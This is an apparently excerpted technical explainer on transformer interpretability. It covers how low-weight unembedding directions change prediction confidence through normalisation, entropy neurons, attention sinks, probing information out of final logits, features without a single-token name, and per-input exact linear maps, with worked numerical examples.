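A component that $W_U$ maps to zero can still affect the output through the final normalisation. Suppose a state is $(3, 4)$, $W_U$ uses only the first coordinate, and, for simplicity, the normalisation scales the state to length 1. The state has length 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6. If there are two possible tokens and their logits differ by 5 times this coordinate, the difference is 3 and the favoured token has a probability of 95.3%.

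Without the second coordinate, the state is $(3, 0)$ and the first coordinate becomes 1.0 after scaling. The difference between the logits rises to 5, and the probability of the more likely token rises to 99.3%. The second coordinate therefore lowers that token's odds from 148:1 to 20:1, even though it favours neither token.

With a full vocabulary, the larger denominator shrinks all differences between logits by the same factor (leaving aside any constants that the normalisation adds). The token ranking stays the same, but the predictions become less confident. In the example, the second coordinate raises the entropy, the average surprisal under the model's own probabilities, from 0.06 to 0.28 bits. Direct logit attribution holds the denominator fixed, so it assigns the second coordinate zero contribution.

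### Entropy neurons

Some units in the last feed-forward layer, called entropy neurons, seem to work this way. In GPT-2 small they have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these probably do something useful. Stolfo and colleagues selected six such neurons and found that they write almost entirely into the weak directions.

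To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the loss, once with the normalisation free to change and once with its denominator fixed. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The small effect with a fixed denominator was expected, because the researchers had chosen neurons with a small direct effect on the logits. The main finding is the larger effect with a free denominator, which the selection did not guarantee.

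In the same test on other models, the normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is confident and right, and prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. It is particularly active in repeated text, where induction heads make the next token easy to predict. In passages of 100 tokens repeated once, keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its average for the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions in the second copy by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions, the reduction was up to 20%.

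The researchers also tested how the strongest induction head affects the neuron. When they redirected the head's attention to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the specific token the head copies. A list of tokens decoded from the head's output on one text would probably show the copied token but not this signal.

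*INTRYGUE* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in answers based on retrieved documents, reports a similar effect in a question-answering task. Replacing the activations of the top 30 entropy neurons with their averages consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which change confidence but are visible through the unembedding. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution, because the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens. The unembedding correctly shows which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses, but that list alone suggests the opposite effect.

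### Do models need this mechanism?

If entropy neurons work through the denominator, they should stop working in a model whose denominator is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, which supports the proposed mechanism.

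Without it, the models' loss on filtered test text was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's. On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss was 130, although its median was only 1.09. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. A hedging neuron might have limited such losses, but unfamiliar tokens may be the main cause, because the filter had removed sequences with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

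They also measured the error from holding LayerNorm's denominator fixed in direct logit attribution. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, the average difference between the attributed and recomputed effects on the correct token's logit was 49% of the recomputed effect's average size. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The 49% figure may overstate the effect on predictions, because part of the error could be an equal shift in all logits, which would not change the softmax output.

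*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterpart to entropy neurons among the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. At one late layer, about 40% of these frequent features are noticeably aligned with the ten weakest directions of $W_U$. Decoding them through the unembedding mostly gives tokens that the model has rarely seen in training, which do not indicate the features' role. Removing one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the output, and fixing the normalisation made this effect much smaller. Other features in the same subspace had almost no effect on entropy, so the subspace cannot encode only confidence.

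Tighidet and colleagues propose that entropy neurons also stop a model from copying its context. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether the answer followed the prompt, the model's training knowledge or neither. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages changed which of the three applied in only 0.1–1.0% of prompts. In three of the five models, this number of changes matched the top 1–2% of 100 random sets of neurons.

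Most of the answers that switched to the context had previously followed neither the context nor training knowledge. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers that had followed neither source switched to the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But only 0.5% of answers based on training knowledge switched, less than the 0.9% for random neurons. This is weak support for the idea that the neurons protect training knowledge.

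The small numbers make more sense given that the test always took the model's most likely token, and a neuron that scales all the logits equally can't change which token that is. A test that compared the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" would be better suited to neurons that regulate confidence.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", the first token, which is usually a marker that opens every text. The head still copies a vector from the sink, but this disturbs the prediction little if the vector lies in the weak directions of $W_U$.

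These directions turned out to serve mainly as a sink. Cancedda had expected them to hold information about the text that later predictions need, separate from the next-token prediction. In LLaMa2 13B, the feed-forward layer in the fourth block writes a very large vector at the first position, almost entirely in the weakest 5%. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it and write a next-token prediction in its place.

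Removing the weak directions from the residual stream soon after the sink forms badly degrades the generated text. When 10% of the directions were removed this way, one continuation became a string of fragments such as "the E, the S". Removing the same number of random directions gave repetitive but grammatical sentences. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from other tokens.

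Two further experiments showed that the first position accounts for most of the effect. In one, Cancedda swapped the weak components between texts at the same position instead of removing them. No tokens precede the first one, so its state is the same in every text and the swap left it unchanged, while all other positions received components from another text. The sharp loss in accuracy from filtering the last 5% disappeared. In the other, removing the weak components only at the first position brought the loss back.

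This is consistent with the work on entropy neurons. Those neurons are in the last layer, so they can still write into the weak directions if the swap happens at an earlier layer. *INTRYGUE* also found that the activity of most entropy neurons correlated negatively with its measure of attention to the sink, which suggests that the two mechanisms are linked. One plausible reason is that induction heads attend to the sink when no text repeats and excite entropy neurons when some does.

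With the sink in place, many other directions could be removed with only modest damage to the model's predictions. Cancedda kept the weakest 5% of directions and removed the 25% just above them after block 12 of LLaMa2 13B, and the loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase is small for removing a quarter of the dimensions, but if the loss is in nats, it raises perplexity by about 31%.

A few other tokens also receive high attention, and in later layers they have larger components in the weak directions than most tokens do. But their states point in a different direction from the first token's, so it is unclear whether they are also sinks. The experiments covered only pretrained LLaMa2 models and 405 English prompts, with a repeat on code.

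### What the final logits still contain

Information can also reach the logits without appearing among the top tokens. If $W_U$ has full rank, 4,096 suitable logits from a model of width 4,096 are enough to determine the normalised final state exactly by solving linear equations. In principle this recovers even the weak directions, though in practice rounding would hide changes as small as 0.0004. Only the length of the state before normalisation is lost completely.

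*What do your logits know?* tested how much of this information is accessible. The researchers showed three vision-language models artificial scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They also blurred or added noise to many of the images. They then trained probes to recover details of the scene from the residual stream, from the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the final logits. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

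| Input to the probe | Error in noise level | Colour of the object in question | Its shape | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.01 | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, two logits per layer | 0.03 | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, top 2 | 0.78 | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, about 70–80 | 0.05 | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
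| Final logits, about 500–600 | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 0.84 |

The paper says the top two logits predict the noise with high accuracy, but their error of 0.78 is only a modest improvement on the baseline of 1.00. The top two logits contain almost no information about colour or shape. With 70–80 logits, the probe recovered the colour as well as it did from the residual stream. Some of this accuracy comes from the question, which may mention the colour, but the researchers could also recover details the question did not mention, though less accurately.

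The probe receives as many numbers from the tuned lens as from the set of 70–80 final logits. It predicted the colour of the object in question better from the final logits, and the number of other objects slightly better from the tuned lens. This fits the paper's general finding that the final layer retains less information about the background.

Someone without access to the model's activations can use this too, because many commercial services return the 20 highest logits for each answer. The probes identified the colour from these logits alone in 37–48% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on how many tokens they tracked across questions. A probe trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance.

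The model may not use any of this information, but the results show that the logits can contain information that the top-ranked tokens don't reveal. If "yes" ranks first and no colour word ranks near the top, the colour can still be encoded in small differences between the logits of tokens unrelated to colour.

### Concepts without a single token

A concept can appear by name in a lens's output only if the vocabulary has a token for it. A name that the tokenizer splits, such as "Dursley", has no row of its own in $W_U$, so a lens could at best show one of the pieces. Some concepts without a token are still easy to recognise from a list of tokens. Sun and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that affects tokens beginning with "R". No single token means "begins with R", but 98 of the 100 tokens that the feature affects most begin with that letter.

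Other features track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. That distance helps to predict a full stop, for example, but no word stands for "halfway through a paragraph". The paragraph features did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. Sonnet 4.5's count of characters in a line may be a similar case, since the Jacobian lens did not show the count while the model was using it.

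Features are hardest to name when their meaning seems to depend on the text. Sun and colleagues describe two middle-layer features that point in opposite directions. In one text, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test this, the researchers steered the model along each direction while it continued a text, and had another language model judge which topic the continuation fitted. The judge rated 4% of the continuations unclear when its examples of the two topics came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. This supports the view that the direction marks the current topic, whatever it is. But the researchers reported these figures for the pairs that responded best to steering, and they can't rule out that the direction has a single general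 meaning that is hard to put into words.

If a feature's meaning changes from text to text, no fixed list of tokens can describe it. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens would have the same problem, because each uses the same matrix for every text at a given layer.

### Exact linear maps for a single input

A map computed separately for each text avoids this restriction. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows how to build one that reproduces a model's final vector almost exactly. The method fixes the attention weights, the denominators of the normalisation layers and the non-linear factors in the feed-forward layers at their values for one text. Everything that remains is linear, so the final vector is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

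$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^* .$$

The asterisks mark the text for which the analyst computed the matrices. The relative error was about one part in a million for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at 32-bit precision.

The Swish activation function, which multiplies $x$ by $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, illustrates this kind of linearity. At $x = 2$, the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we fix the multiplier at 0.881, the function becomes $0.881x$, which is linear and gives the same output at $x = 2$. At $x = 2.1$, however, it gives 1.850, while Swish gives 1.871.

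The derivatives behind the Jacobian lens predict the effect of a small change in the input, whereas Golden's matrices reproduce the output. At $x = 2$, the ordinary derivative is 1.091. It correctly predicts that raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.109, to 1.871. But multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is not the correct output.

Exactness for one input is also a weaker result than it sounds, because infinitely many matrices map any given non-zero vector to any desired output, however non-linear the model is. Golden's matrices are interesting because they follow the model's own computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions in Llama 3.2 3B decode to possible next words such as "most" and "one".

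Golden also reports that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and concludes that the models work in very low-dimensional subspaces. However, a matrix that has to produce only one output vector needs only one direction. Comparing the matrices across many texts would give better evidence about the model as a whole.

A map of this kind also misses the effect of the weak directions on confidence. For the state $(3, 4)$, fixing the length at 5 gives a map that divides the first coordinate by 5 and correctly returns 0.6. Removing the second coordinate gives $(3, 0)$ and makes the model more confident, raising the true value to 1.0, but the map still returns 0.6.
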